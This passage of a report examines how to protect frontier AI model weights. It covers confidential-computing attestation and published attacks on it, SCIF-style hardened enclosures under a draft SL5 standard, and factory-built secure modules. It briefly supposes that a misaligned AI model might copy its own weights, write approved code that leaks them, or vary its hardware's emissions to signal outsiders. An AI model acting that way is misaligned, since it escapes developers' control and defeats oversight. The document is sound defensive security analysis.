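The most familiar remedy for a stolen key is revocation. Once somebody reports the theft, the processor's vendor adds the key to a list of keys that verifiers should reject. But the theft is hard to notice because the thief copies the key and leaves the original in place. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, adds that the vendor may take time to act on a report, and proposes letting the organization running a machine withdraw its approval directly.

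A developer can also keep a list of known processors and refuse all others. Each chip has a unique identifier, and the vendor's certificate ties the attestation key to it. A key stolen from a second-hand server is then useless, because that server's identifier is not on the list. In Sakurai's design, the owner of a group of servers signs a certificate for each chip, and the verifier checks it after the normal attestation. The prototype handles Intel, AMD and Arm formats and adds about five milliseconds on Intel systems. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. AMD gives registered cloud providers separate signing keys, which show that a report came from a particular provider.

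Some schemes check location more directly. Data Center Execution Assurance links the TEE to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that the cloud provider has certified. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of where chips are physically located. Its members check each new machine by measures such as seeing it in person, and a majority must approve the addition. TPMs have had security flaws of their own. Sakurai's objection that they take 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond is less serious, because half a second hardly matters when a server is about to load terabytes of weights.

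All of these checks depend on the approved site keeping attackers away from its machines. Sakurai explicitly does not cover attackers who can physically reach a listed server. A list of approved chips therefore stops a thief who uses a server at home, but not the owner of a listed building or anyone the owner lets in.

### "Out of scope" in three kinds of building

Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to stop these physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) therefore offers no mitigation. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalog of security flaws, citing a 2021 paper in which it had described the limits of its memory encryption. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for DDR5.

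The companies stated these limits in advance. But many customers bought TEEs so that they wouldn't have to trust the machine's operator, and Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain services that had built their security on the assumption that they didn't have to. How much these limits matter to an AI developer depends on who controls the building that houses the machines.

In a large commercial cloud, the vendors' position is reasonable. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, points out that the same company usually owns the hardware and operates the hypervisor. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against that company as hypervisor operator but not as hardware owner. This makes sense if different people do the two jobs. A technician who can open a server may have no administrator account, and an administrator may work far from the building. TEE.fail requires both physical and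 administrator access, so two employees would have to conspire, or one would have to gain both kinds of access. The company as a whole already has both, so the developer is relying on contracts, audits and the provider's reputation for protection against the company itself.

On a customer's own site, the party that the developer most wants to keep out may have physical access to the server. A hospital's IT department, for example, may have the administrator accounts and the keys to the server room, with nobody from the AI lab present. NVIDIA's engineers place sophisticated physical attacks outside their design. NVIDIA's blueprint for such sites lists four kinds of risk that it does not cover, including application bugs and an operator who shuts the service down, but the list omits physical attack. A developer should read the blueprint's promise to protect weights as protection from a customer's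 software and remote administrators. If the customer itself might steal the weights, the server needs physical protection that the customer cannot remove unnoticed.

If a data center is in a foreign country, that country's government may be able to order the operator to give it physical access to the servers. It could use specialists and better instruments than a hobbyist has, and take as much time as it needs. Standard attestation does not show which country a server is in. An ownership certificate can identify the operator, but the operator still has to obey local law. Confidential computing on today's processors is therefore weak protection on its own for weights that the host government badly wants.

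Vendors can choose to defend against attacks outside their stated threat models. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described a physical attack that could let an attacker run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, the small processor that manages SEV-SNP. AMD classed the attack as outside its threat model but released firmware mitigations.

### Breaking in with software alone

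Confidential computing is supposed to stop a malicious host that uses only software, but several attacks published in 2026 bypassed it without requiring special equipment.

| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | What the researchers achieved | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Control of the host's software | AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Recovered a private key and ran code with kernel privileges in a confidential virtual machine | AMD released patches in July and October 2025 |
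| Five flaws in TDX 1.5 | Control of the hypervisor or, for some, another confidential virtual machine | Intel processors with TDX | Full control of a confidential virtual machine through one flaw; leaks of TDX's own memory through four | Intel fixed all five |
| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and boot firmware | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and altered protected memory; forged attestation | AMD released server patches in November and December 2025 |
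| BadFuse | Control of the host and its firmware | AMD EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP | Extracted the secret behind the chip's attestation keys | AMD saw no need for action |

The German research center CISPA discovered StackWarp, a flaw that it says bypasses core protections of confidential virtual machines. According to The Hacker News (2026), a single faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit private key using StackWarp.

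*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that modifies the server's boot firmware, which AMD's design already treats as untrusted. The modified firmware interferes with the AMD Secure Processor while it sets up memory protection. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and lists only a loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter data, but the researchers say they could also read protected memory. A developer guarding weights should plan for the researchers' version, because an attacker who can read the weights can steal them without altering anything.

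Like Fabricked, *Staleus* (2026) and *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) broke SEV-SNP by interfering with how the same security processor uses memory. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed another firmware flaw, rated 8.5, that could expose confidential virtual machines.

Patches can deal with most of these flaws if the key service rejects machines with older firmware. BadFuse, an attack described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), undermines that check. SEV-SNP derives a different attestation key for each firmware version from a root secret in the chip, so a thief who steals an old version's key should be unable to impersonate a patched machine. BadFuse extracts the root secret, which lets an attacker produce valid keys for every version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That flaw dates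 from 2021, but an attacker can still run old firmware on their own server. The safest response for a developer is to take Milan processors off its approved list, or to accept only individual chips that have always been in trusted hands.

#### Flaws found with the help of AI

A joint review by Google and Intel found the five TDX flaws. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) describe the review in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*. They used Google's Gemini model for analysis, along with manual review and their own testing tools. SecurityWeek reports that the five-month project also found 35 bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements. Two conventional code-analysis programs had found little.

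The most serious flaw involved live migration, which moves a virtual machine from one server to another while it runs. Live migration and another new feature had added almost 35,000 lines of code to the software that enforces TDX's protection. More trusted code means more places for mistakes, and attackers can use AI to look for them too. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the five flaws against its customers.

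### Side channels

A side channel reveals secret data indirectly, through effects of a computation such as its timing or power use. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) showed that a malicious host can track which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine is using. Before a language model can process a question, software on the CPU looks up each piece of text in a table. The researchers reconstructed users' questions from the pattern of these lookups. GPU protection did not prevent this, because the leak happened before the text reached the GPU.

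The attack in *TDXRay* worked on three generations of Intel server processors, and Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind. AMD likewise says the techniques are known and out of scope for its own products. *TDXRay* presents a safer lookup method for one model, Llama 3.2, and describes the slowdown as acceptable.

TDXRay recovered users' questions rather than model weights. The questions leaked because the entries the software looks up depend on the user's words, whereas a standard model multiplies its weights in much the same order whatever their values are. The key that decrypts the weights is a more tempting target because it is so short. Hornetz and colleagues also recovered an encryption key, although from a benchmark program with a well-known weakness. A separate attack called PowerHooK extracted parts of encryption keys by measuring power use. AMD considers it a new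 way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

Weights can leak through side channels. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. AMD's newer processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor to prevent such attacks. TEE.fail got around this protection by reading the memory wires directly.

### Approved code that leaks

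Attestation can only detect changes to what its fingerprints cover. Shen and Qin describe an attack in which the host added code to a virtual machine's kernel through configuration tables that the startup fingerprint left out, so the machine still passed attestation.

A server also passes the check if the approved program contains malicious code from a compromised build machine, or has a bug that a remote user might trigger with a carefully written request.

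Even code without bugs can leak the weights if an attacker chooses how to combine its parts. A GPU runs many small programs, called kernels, one after another. One approved kernel might copy a block of memory and another might send out a result. Both have ordinary uses, but an attacker could run the first on the weights and the second on the copy to send the weights out. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call this a composition attack in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and say that current accelerators have nothing to prevent it.

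Their draft mentions two possible defenses. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the accelerator's firmware checks both the individual operations and their sequence. A developer could instead merge the kernels into larger ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. The second approach does not require a chipmaker's cooperation, but it makes the software harder to write.

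### What remains outside a working TEE

Even if the hardware has no flaws and the approved code is correct, a thief can look for another copy of the weights. Training produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and developers may also keep backups and copies for researchers. If the developer trains the model on ordinary servers, the whole system's security depends on the training cluster, which many more engineers may need to use.

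Confidential computing also leaves weights exposed to the people who approve the software. An engineer who can sign new code and add its fingerprint to the approved list can authorize a program that copies the weights out, and the key service would treat that program as legitimate. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models, and would test all code before signing it. They also count a misaligned AI model as a possible insider, because it might try to copy its own weights. Attestation offers little help if such a model wrote some of the approved code.

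Answers leave the TEE by design, so it does nothing to prevent distillation.

### How much a partial barrier is worth

The usual reply to this record is that a barrier can be useful without stopping everyone. On an ordinary server, one stolen administrator password may be enough to read the weights. With a well-maintained TEE, the same intruder also needs an unpatched flaw, a way to tamper with the hardware, or help from somebody who signs code. Most insiders and most remote intruders have none of these. Google's reviewers found a flaw that broke TDX completely, but they still recommend it as one layer among several, "especially against insider risk".

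This argument is convincing for servers that a developer would have used anyway. Adding a TEE to a guarded data center removes the easiest routes to the weights, and the guards are there to prevent the costly physical attacks that remain. The argument is much weaker when confidential computing is the reason a developer sends weights to a customer or country it would otherwise have avoided. The TEE may reduce the danger at the new site, but the developer created that danger by putting another copy within reach of people who can open the server.

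## What does a physically hardened enclosure stop?

A hardened enclosure protects weights by denying an attacker the time and privacy needed to work on the machines that hold them. It also weakens the radio and electrical signals those machines give off. Chipmakers do not promise that their trusted execution environments (TEEs) will stop serious physical attacks, so the building has to stop them.

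### Physical routes to the weights

An attacker who can open a server can put an interposer between the processor and its memory, as researchers did in the memory-bus attacks on Intel and AMD chips. Accelerators are harder to tap, but *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, warns that hardware probing or a firmware bypass could recover readable weights even with confidential computing switched on. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common way to bypass firmware checks, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. A chip with no protection against such "voltage glitches" may accept the replacement firmware.

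A device that an attacker adds to a cable, memory slot or empty card slot can keep working after the attacker leaves. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a card in an empty slot could read GPU memory directly, as network cards do, though not while confidential computing is on.

Stealing a drive takes less skill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that the drive may hold a training checkpoint, which is a portable copy of the model. Encryption helps only if the developer applied it to everything on the drive.

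Chips also give off faint radio waves and draw slightly different amounts of current depending on the data they process. An attacker can record these signals with a nearby antenna or an instrument on the power line. Here too, the short decryption key is a more likely target than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside.

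An attacker who alters equipment in the factory, in transit or during a repair doesn't have to enter the building, because the owner's staff will bring the device inside. A backdoor built into the chip could bypass every other protection.

### From the fence to the rack

The most detailed public rules for keeping out this kind of attacker are US intelligence's rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings that the government has accredited for handling its most sensitive intelligence. The directive that governs SCIFs is ICD 705, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the construction details. The 2021 edition's change history lists only one addition, a chapter on officers from allied countries.

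Thiergart and colleagues apply some of these rules to AI data centers in their draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), RAND's highest grade. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes engineers from AI labs, government and data center companies. Version 0.1, from March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also predicts that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years. The draft standard requires every machine with network access to the protected models and secrets to be inside a "Red Zone", an area built to SCIF rules.

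| Layer, from outside in | Attack | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fence, controlled building, controlled area | An intruder approaching with tools | Detects and delays |
| Interlocking doors | Following an employee in; borrowing a badge | Prevents most attempts |
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Breaking or cutting through | Delays |
| Bars and treatment at openings | Crawling through a duct; picking up signals from a pipe | Prevents entry; weakens signals |
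| Radio shielding and filtered power | Reading emissions from outside the room | Prevents, if the shielding is good enough |
| Alarms and motion sensors | Entry when nobody authorized is there | Detects |
| Protected cables | Tapping a line after it leaves the room | Delays and detects |
| Two-person access | A lone insider or visiting technician | Deters and detects |
| Shielded racks | A receiver hidden inside the room | Prevents, if the rack stays closed |
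| Inspection of equipment | A device planted before delivery or during repair | Detects some |

#### Doors, walls and alarms

The outermost layers mainly give the guards more warning. A SCIF may need only one, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate or an office building with its own alarms and access controls. The government requires at least one such layer for every SCIF outside the United States.

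The SL5 draft requires a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, at each entrance to a Red Zone. Anyone entering has to prove their identity in more than one way, for example with a badge and a code, and sensors check that nobody has followed them in. Emergency exits are harder to control because people must be able to leave in a fire. The SCIF rules require that these doors can't be opened from outside and that an alarm sounds whenever one opens.

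The basic SCIF wall is three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with soundproofing between the studs. Builders must add steel mesh or half-inch plywood if staff leave secret material out in a room that has no outer layer of security. For many SCIFs abroad, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires five minutes of protection against forced entry and refers builders to these reinforced walls. The barrier must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can crawl in above the ceiling tiles or below a raised floor. The floor and ceiling must resist a break-in as well as the walls do.

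Delaying an intruder for five minutes helps only if guards arrive in that time. SCIF rules give guards 15 minutes to respond if the secrets are in approved safes or an outer layer of security surrounds the room, and five minutes otherwise. An AI data center can't lock its weights away at night, because accelerators in service hold them in readable form around the clock. The SL5 draft sets a five-minute limit for material outside approved containers, which seems to include a running server. Five minutes is still long enough to plug in a small device, so after an alarm the staff would have to search the machines as well as catch the intruder.

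The US government has much stricter requirements in countries where the threat from foreign intelligence is highest. If secret material there must be stored outside a safe, it has to be in a vault, for example one with at least eight inches of reinforced concrete on all sides, and Americans with security clearances have to be present around the clock. A developer who keeps frontier weights in such a country behind ordinary data center walls accepts a risk that the government does not accept for its own secret material.

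#### Openings for air, power and cooling

Utilities have to pass through the enclosure's walls. The SCIF rules require steel bars or a grille across most ducts larger than 96 square inches, and an inspection hatch so staff can check that nobody has cut them. Metal pipes can carry signals out of the room, so specialists may have them grounded or fitted with a nonconductive section. Electrical power should enter at a single point, which leaves fewer lines to filter and inspect.

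These rules are harder to follow in a data center than in an office because of the heat. One NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 can produce about 86 kilowatts, all of which has to leave the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. For liquid cooling, the pipes inside the enclosure could form a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside, so no coolant enters or leaves.

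#### Emissions

TEMPEST is the US government's name for its standards on stopping equipment from leaking information through stray signals. In a SCIF, a TEMPEST specialist decides whether the room needs shielding, which may be a layer of metal foil between the boards of the wall. The SL5 draft requires radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning for every Red Zone. Power conditioning smooths out the variations an eavesdropper could read from the power line. The draft also bans wireless devices. Ordinary data centers have little of this protection, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient emissions controls outside classified settings.

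The draft adds shielded racks for machines that run the most sensitive models. The racks reduce signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. They are a second barrier if the room's shielding fails, and they protect against a receiver hidden inside the room. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need to meet the full specification.

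The government's rules are changing too. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, October 2025) described a stricter ICD 705 with shielding built into walls, ceilings and doors, and advised contractors that many existing SCIFs would need to be completely rebuilt. In May 2026 the government withdrew its demand that contractors submit upgrade plans. According to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), the 2021 edition still applies, but a revision is coming, and already accredited facilities may have to meet it. A company designing a secure data center now would be wise to leave room for more shielding.

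#### Cables, people and deliveries

The SL5 draft requires cables that leave the Red Zone from machines holding weights to run through a protected distribution system, which means hardened conduit with alarms. SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. An attacker then has to get into the conduit unnoticed before trying to break the encryption.

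Inside the Red Zone, at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Only staff who have passed the company's deepest vetting may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including a chipmaker's repair technician, needs a vetted escort the whole time, and the company logs what they do. The two-person rule works only if the second person understands the job well enough to notice someone adding an extra part to a server.

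The draft calls for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests of delivered equipment before it goes into use and periodically afterward. Staff would also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware and block the host's access to their memory. Sampling works well for finding a fault that affects a whole shipment, but it can easily miss a single server that an intelligence agency altered. SCIF rules also guard against tampering during the building's construction. In countries with a serious technical threat, trained observers watch uncleared construction workers, and Americans with Top Secret clearance close up the walls.

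### Tamper resistance, evidence and response

Designers can also protect the equipment against an attacker who has got past the doors. Tamper-resistant equipment is hard to open or probe, which slows the attacker down. Tamper-evident equipment shows afterward, for example by a broken seal, that someone has opened it. Tamper-responding equipment detects the attack as it happens and destroys the data the attacker wants.

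A seal is cheap and lets staff open a machine for repairs, as long as they record the old seal and fit a new one. But it reveals tampering only when someone checks it, and by then the weights may be gone. Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but they think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data center's accelerators without detection. That is reassuring for a treaty inspector worried about thousands of chips, but a thief may need to open only one server to steal the weights.

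Equipment that responds to tampering usually has a fine conducting mesh around it. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills or cuts through it. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. A battery keeps the sensors running if an attacker cuts the power. When the sensors detect an attack, the equipment erases its keys, which engineers call zeroization. Some commercial hardware security modules already do this, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

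Some enclosures calculate the key from tiny physical irregularities in their own walls instead of storing it, a technique called a physical unclonable function. Drilling a hole changes the irregularities, so the equipment can no longer produce the key. This protects a switched-off machine without needing a battery. Once the machine is running and has derived its key, sensors still have to monitor the walls and trigger an erasure if something changes.

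Erasing the key makes the encrypted copy on the drives unreadable but leaves the unencrypted weights in the accelerators' memory. The system must also clear these by overwriting them or cutting the power. A false alarm would then take the model out of service until staff inspected the machine and obtained the key again. An operator who gets too many false alarms may be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive.

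Current accelerators have too little of this protection for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want it for every part that holds unencrypted data, including the computing cores and memory, but they are unsure whether suitable chips will be available in time. The best existing devices with this protection are small. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating in FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

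The protected boundary can go around a chip, a tray, a rack or a whole building. Putting it around a rack or building is quicker because designers do not have to rework the accelerator. An attacker also has to get through the boundary before bringing tools to the chip. But if the boundary fails, the attacker can reach every machine inside.

### Combining the enclosure with a TEE

An enclosure and a TEE cover much of each other's weaknesses. Memory-bus attacks require someone to fit an interposer to a server and then work on it, and nobody in a well-run Red Zone has the privacy to do that. The TEE limits what the people allowed inside can read. A guard who can walk up to a rack cannot see the weights, and an administrator with full control of the host software sees only encrypted data unless the TEE has a flaw.

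Suppose a technician comes to replace a faulty server. If the developer has encrypted everything on the drives, the old server will hold nothing useful once it is powered off. If the technician tries to add an interposer to the new server, the escort may notice, and a later inspection may find it. Without the enclosure, the technician could take all night to fit the interposer. They might not need one if there were no TEE, because they might be able to copy the weights through an administrator account.

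The enclosure also strengthens the defense against stolen attestation keys, because it keeps attackers away from the chips on a developer's approved list.

When someone else owns the building, the developer also needs evidence that the enclosure is intact. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation from the chips to the whole site by adding tamper-evident cameras and access records that outsiders can check. A developer could then withhold the key if a door had opened unexpectedly. Much of the technology exists, but Aarne says it needs further development and common standards.

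The security field seems to want both kinds of protection. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a "secure weight module", which is specialized tamper-resistant hardware for holding weights, came eighth.

### Repairs, insiders and rules written for paper

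The main practical objection is that data center hardware breaks. If one accelerator in a hundred needed repair each year, a site with 100,000 of them would have almost three repairs a day. Each repair would bring people and new parts into the Red Zone. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure after closing it, and suggest installing spare accelerators so that staff can leave failed ones in place. Leaving failed chips in place is easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks than in Google's TPU systems, where each chip connects to its neighbors in a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

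The forum post *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* argues that if the owner guards the site like a military base, the box around the chips only has to slow an intruder down and make the break-in noticeable. This lower requirement removes much of the hardest engineering and lets staff open the box for repairs and spot checks. The post adds that the owner must notice a breach even if someone has hacked the cameras, and must be ready to respond seriously.

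The post's example is the theft of GPUs, which it assumes a thief would need months to put to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly judges that existing fences and cameras are probably enough to stop chip theft if several parties monitor them together, and that preventing weight theft is harder. Guards can stop a truck full of GPUs at the gate, but because a copied file can't be recalled, detecting an intruder protects weights only if the response comes before the copy leaves. Automatic key erasure and a slow outgoing connection both help with that. If the response is fast enough, the post's approach is sound for a site its owner controls, but it does not carry over to a customer's building, where the suspected thief employs the guards.

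Insiders are harder to stop because they are authorized to enter. Two-person access forces a thief to recruit or deceive a second employee, but a state has the resources to try. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough against such an opponent, and say that government help may be necessary. Under their draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building, whereas a government official accredits a SCIF. Their open questions include whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

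SCIF rules are also poorly suited to a server hall. Much of their detail covers returning documents to a safe, keeping people outside from overhearing conversations, and preventing colleagues from reading each other's screens. Soundproofing does almost nothing to protect weights, though it helps protect the algorithmic secrets that researchers discuss aloud.

The Task Force largely accepts this objection. Its draft uses only part of ICD 705, and how much applies depends on whether a company is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research. The Task Force writes that SL5 "may generally warrant an updated version of ICD 705", with additional rules for AI data centers. Those rules would have to specify whether protected machines need their own rack, room or building, and how to keep shared power, cooling and fire suppression systems from becoming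 a path between Red Zones.

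## Can a secure data center be built in a factory and shipped to a site?

Several companies build shielded server rooms in factories and ship them to customers. The small ones suit ordinary servers but cannot cool even one rack of NVIDIA's current accelerators. Larger secure modules look feasible, and the US military has asked companies to propose some, but they would still need power, cooling, guards and official approval at the site.

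### From steel box to server room

Armag's *High-Security Modular Data Centers* describes modules with continuously welded walls of quarter-inch steel, which slow a break-in and block radio signals. The American manufacturer offers 60 to 5,000 square feet of interior space, air or liquid cooling, and up to 100 decibels of shielding. The SL5 Task Force's draft sets the same shielding figure for its shielded racks. Builders can add soundproofing, a shielded door, alarms and fire suppression at the factory.

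Adamo Security's *Server Room & Workstations (RapidX340)* is a simpler product, a 40-foot shipping container split into a server room for up to four racks and an office for up to four people. Adamo builds it to the SCIF rules, with the minimum recommended protection against stray signals. Stronger radio shielding costs extra. The module comes prepared for security systems, so the buyer may still have to install them.

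A buyer can also convert an ordinary data center module, which usually has insulated metal panels on a steel frame and no radio shielding. Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* gives a maker's account of the work:

1. Inspectors compare the frame, walls and openings with the SCIF rules and find out where the module came from.
2. Workers strip out the walls and ceiling, install a continuous layer of foil or sheet metal on all six sides, and add more layers for soundproofing.
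3. They put filters on the power lines and waveguides in the air ducts, and bond each of these to the metal layer. A waveguide here is a metal tube that lets air through but is too narrow for the radio waves that builders want to block.
4. They replace the doors with shielded, soundproof ones.
5. They install alarms and access controls, in coordination with the official who will accredit the room.

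The module is out of service during this work, and its computers may have to come out. Any uncertainty about who built the module, and from what materials, is harder to fix. Specialists may have to search it for hidden devices, and Armag warns that it may still fail accreditation. Armag sells purpose-built modules, so it has an interest in concluding that these can cost no more than a conversion. But its concern about the module's history is valid, because new walls do not remove a device hidden in the frame.

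### The journey and the inspection

Before shipping, the factory powers up the finished module and runs it as it would run on site. In *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write that US trucks need no special permit if they are at most 102 inches wide and weigh at most 80,000 pounds in total, which leaves about 24 tons for the module. They add that loads wider than roughly 16 feet can need a bridge review of one to three weeks in each state.

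Armor and AI racks use up that allowance quickly. A 40-foot shell of quarter-inch steel weighs about seven tons. Ten racks at 4,000 pounds each add 20 tons, so the module is over the limit before anyone installs cooling or power equipment. Bontigui and colleagues report that companies may also be limited to shipping one or two high-value AI racks at a time, because insurers will not cover more on one trailer. A large module may travel empty, so people would have to bring the most sensitive equipment in through the door at the site.

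A crane sets the module on a foundation, and crews connect power, cooling and network lines. Testing a full data center on site takes three to eight months, according to Bontigui and colleagues, because the utility supply, generators and batteries are first connected there. A single small module should take less time.

A government official must also accredit any module that will be used as a SCIF. In the 2017 edition of its specifications, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that manufacturers' claims that their modules can be accredited without modification "may not be accurate". It advised buyers to involve the official before ordering materials or signing contracts. The official also considers the site's surroundings, such as fences, neighbors and how soon guards can arrive, which a manufacturer can't settle in advance.

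### The case for building in a factory

Building identical modules makes inspection easier, because a security team can take one apart, record how it should look, and compare every later module with that record. UC Davis' project *Modular, Agile and Sustainable AI Datacenters* makes a similar case for certifying the electrical, fire and structural safety of a design in advance. But a flaw in the design will be in every copy, and an intelligence agency may be able to buy a copy to study.

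Building in a factory also keeps most construction workers away from the site. Crusoe's data center campus in Abilene, Texas, needed more than 9,000 workers at its peak, and no developer could vet that many people as thoroughly as an SL5 facility requires. A factory can use a smaller, permanent workforce behind its own access controls. This matters most abroad, where the SCIF rules on construction workers are strictest. A module from a secured factory in the United States avoids much of the supervision those rules require, provided that somebody guards it in transit.

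Building in a factory can also save time, because factory work and site preparation can happen at once. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that it shortens the construction of ordinary data centers by seven to nine months, or about 36%. However, they estimate a wait of more than 12 months for modular products from Vertiv, a large equipment maker. Special shielding could lengthen the wait, since even ordinary customization can add about eight weeks.

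A module on a customer's premises gives the developer a boundary of its own design, but the customer still controls the land around it. Armag advertises that owners can relocate its modules, but a thief with a crane and a truck could also move one. A module that holds weights on an untrusted site therefore needs sensors that trigger erasure of its keys when somebody opens or moves it.

### Sealing the module until it is retired

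A module's owner could avoid most repairs by locking the door, leaving failed machines in place and replacing the whole module at the end of its life. Bauer reports in *The security solution found inside shipping containers* that some operators already do this, and wipe the servers when they retire the module.

Two recent designs for protecting AI models from foreign states would suit a factory-built module, though neither requires one. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) started from the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every unnecessary feature. Their site has few staff, restricted deliveries, fixed software and no networking, and is meant for users who can accept delays and interruptions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND considered SL5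 unattainable in 2024, but now considers proven technology sufficient for this narrow kind of facility, which it recommends for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Whether sealing a module is practical depends on how often its hardware fails. In a module with four 72-GPU racks, for example, the GPUs might sit in trays of four, with one failed GPU disabling its whole tray. If 1% of GPUs fail each year, the module loses about 18% of its trays in five years, which spare capacity could cover, but at 5% a year it loses about 63%. Pumps and filters also need maintenance, so they are better placed in a separate compartment that technicians can enter without reaching the servers.

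Fixed software gives an attacker fewer chances to insert malicious code, but it delays fixes for security flaws. A sealed module would need a secure way to receive chipmakers' patches for their trusted execution environments (TEEs), or enough isolation to be safe without them. When retiring the module, the developer should remove its processors from the list of chips that may receive keys, because a buyer of the old servers could extract the processors' attestation keys.

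### One rack against five tons of cooling

The Adamo module has five tons of cooling. Each ton removes 3.517 kilowatts (kW) of heat, for a total of 17.6 kW. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so 17.6 kW is also roughly the most power the module's racks can use. That allows about 4.4 kW for each of four racks, less whatever heat comes from people and lights. Adamo Security's *Server Room (RapidX320)*, a 20-foot version, also has five tons of cooling for four racks.

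| NVIDIA system, one rack | Power | How the heat leaves | Multiple of the module's 17.6 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 132 kW | 115 kW by liquid, 17 kW by air | 7.5 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 132–140 kW | About 90% by liquid, 10% by air | 7.5–8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | Liquid | 12.9 |

The figures for the first two racks come from the server maker HPE. They are higher than the 86 kW that 72 GPUs give off because a rack also contains processors, switches and other equipment. Even if a separate liquid system removed most of the GB200 rack's heat, the remaining 17 kW would use almost all of the module's air conditioning capacity.

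The 227 kW for Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's planning figure for the highest power setting, and a rack will often use less. According to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), the system has no fans, so no air conditioner could cool it. It accepts coolant as warm as 45°C. In a cool climate, outdoor radiators can cool the liquid to that temperature for most of the year without a chiller, which means less equipment beside the module.

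Rack power rose by 72% from GB200 to Vera Rubin, so a module with just enough cooling for the older rack cannot run the newer one at full power. The next change may take longer, because Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra has reportedly been delayed to 2028 by problems with a circuit board that connects the rack's parts (James, 2026). A module built for today's rack design may therefore stay useful somewhat longer than its buyer expected.

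### Pipes and power lines through a shielded wall

Liquid cooling makes the holes in the wall much smaller. To remove 227 kW of heat with air that warms by 15°C, fans would need to move about 12.5 cubic meters per second through ducts with a cross-section of about 2.5 square meters. Water that warms by 10°C can remove the same heat at 5.4 liters per second through a pipe about six centimeters wide. NVIDIA's normal design has two separate coolant loops, so only the outer one needs to cross the wall.

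The pipe is still a hole in the shielding. An empty round metal pipe blocks radio waves below a cutoff frequency, which in gigahertz is about 18 divided by the pipe's width in centimeters. A six-centimeter pipe therefore blocks only waves below about 3 gigahertz, well short of the 10 gigahertz in the SL5 draft's specification for racks. Filling the pipe with water lowers the cutoff to roughly 0.3 gigahertz, because radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water. Water absorbs the highest frequencies within a short distance, but signals just above the cutoff can travel farther.

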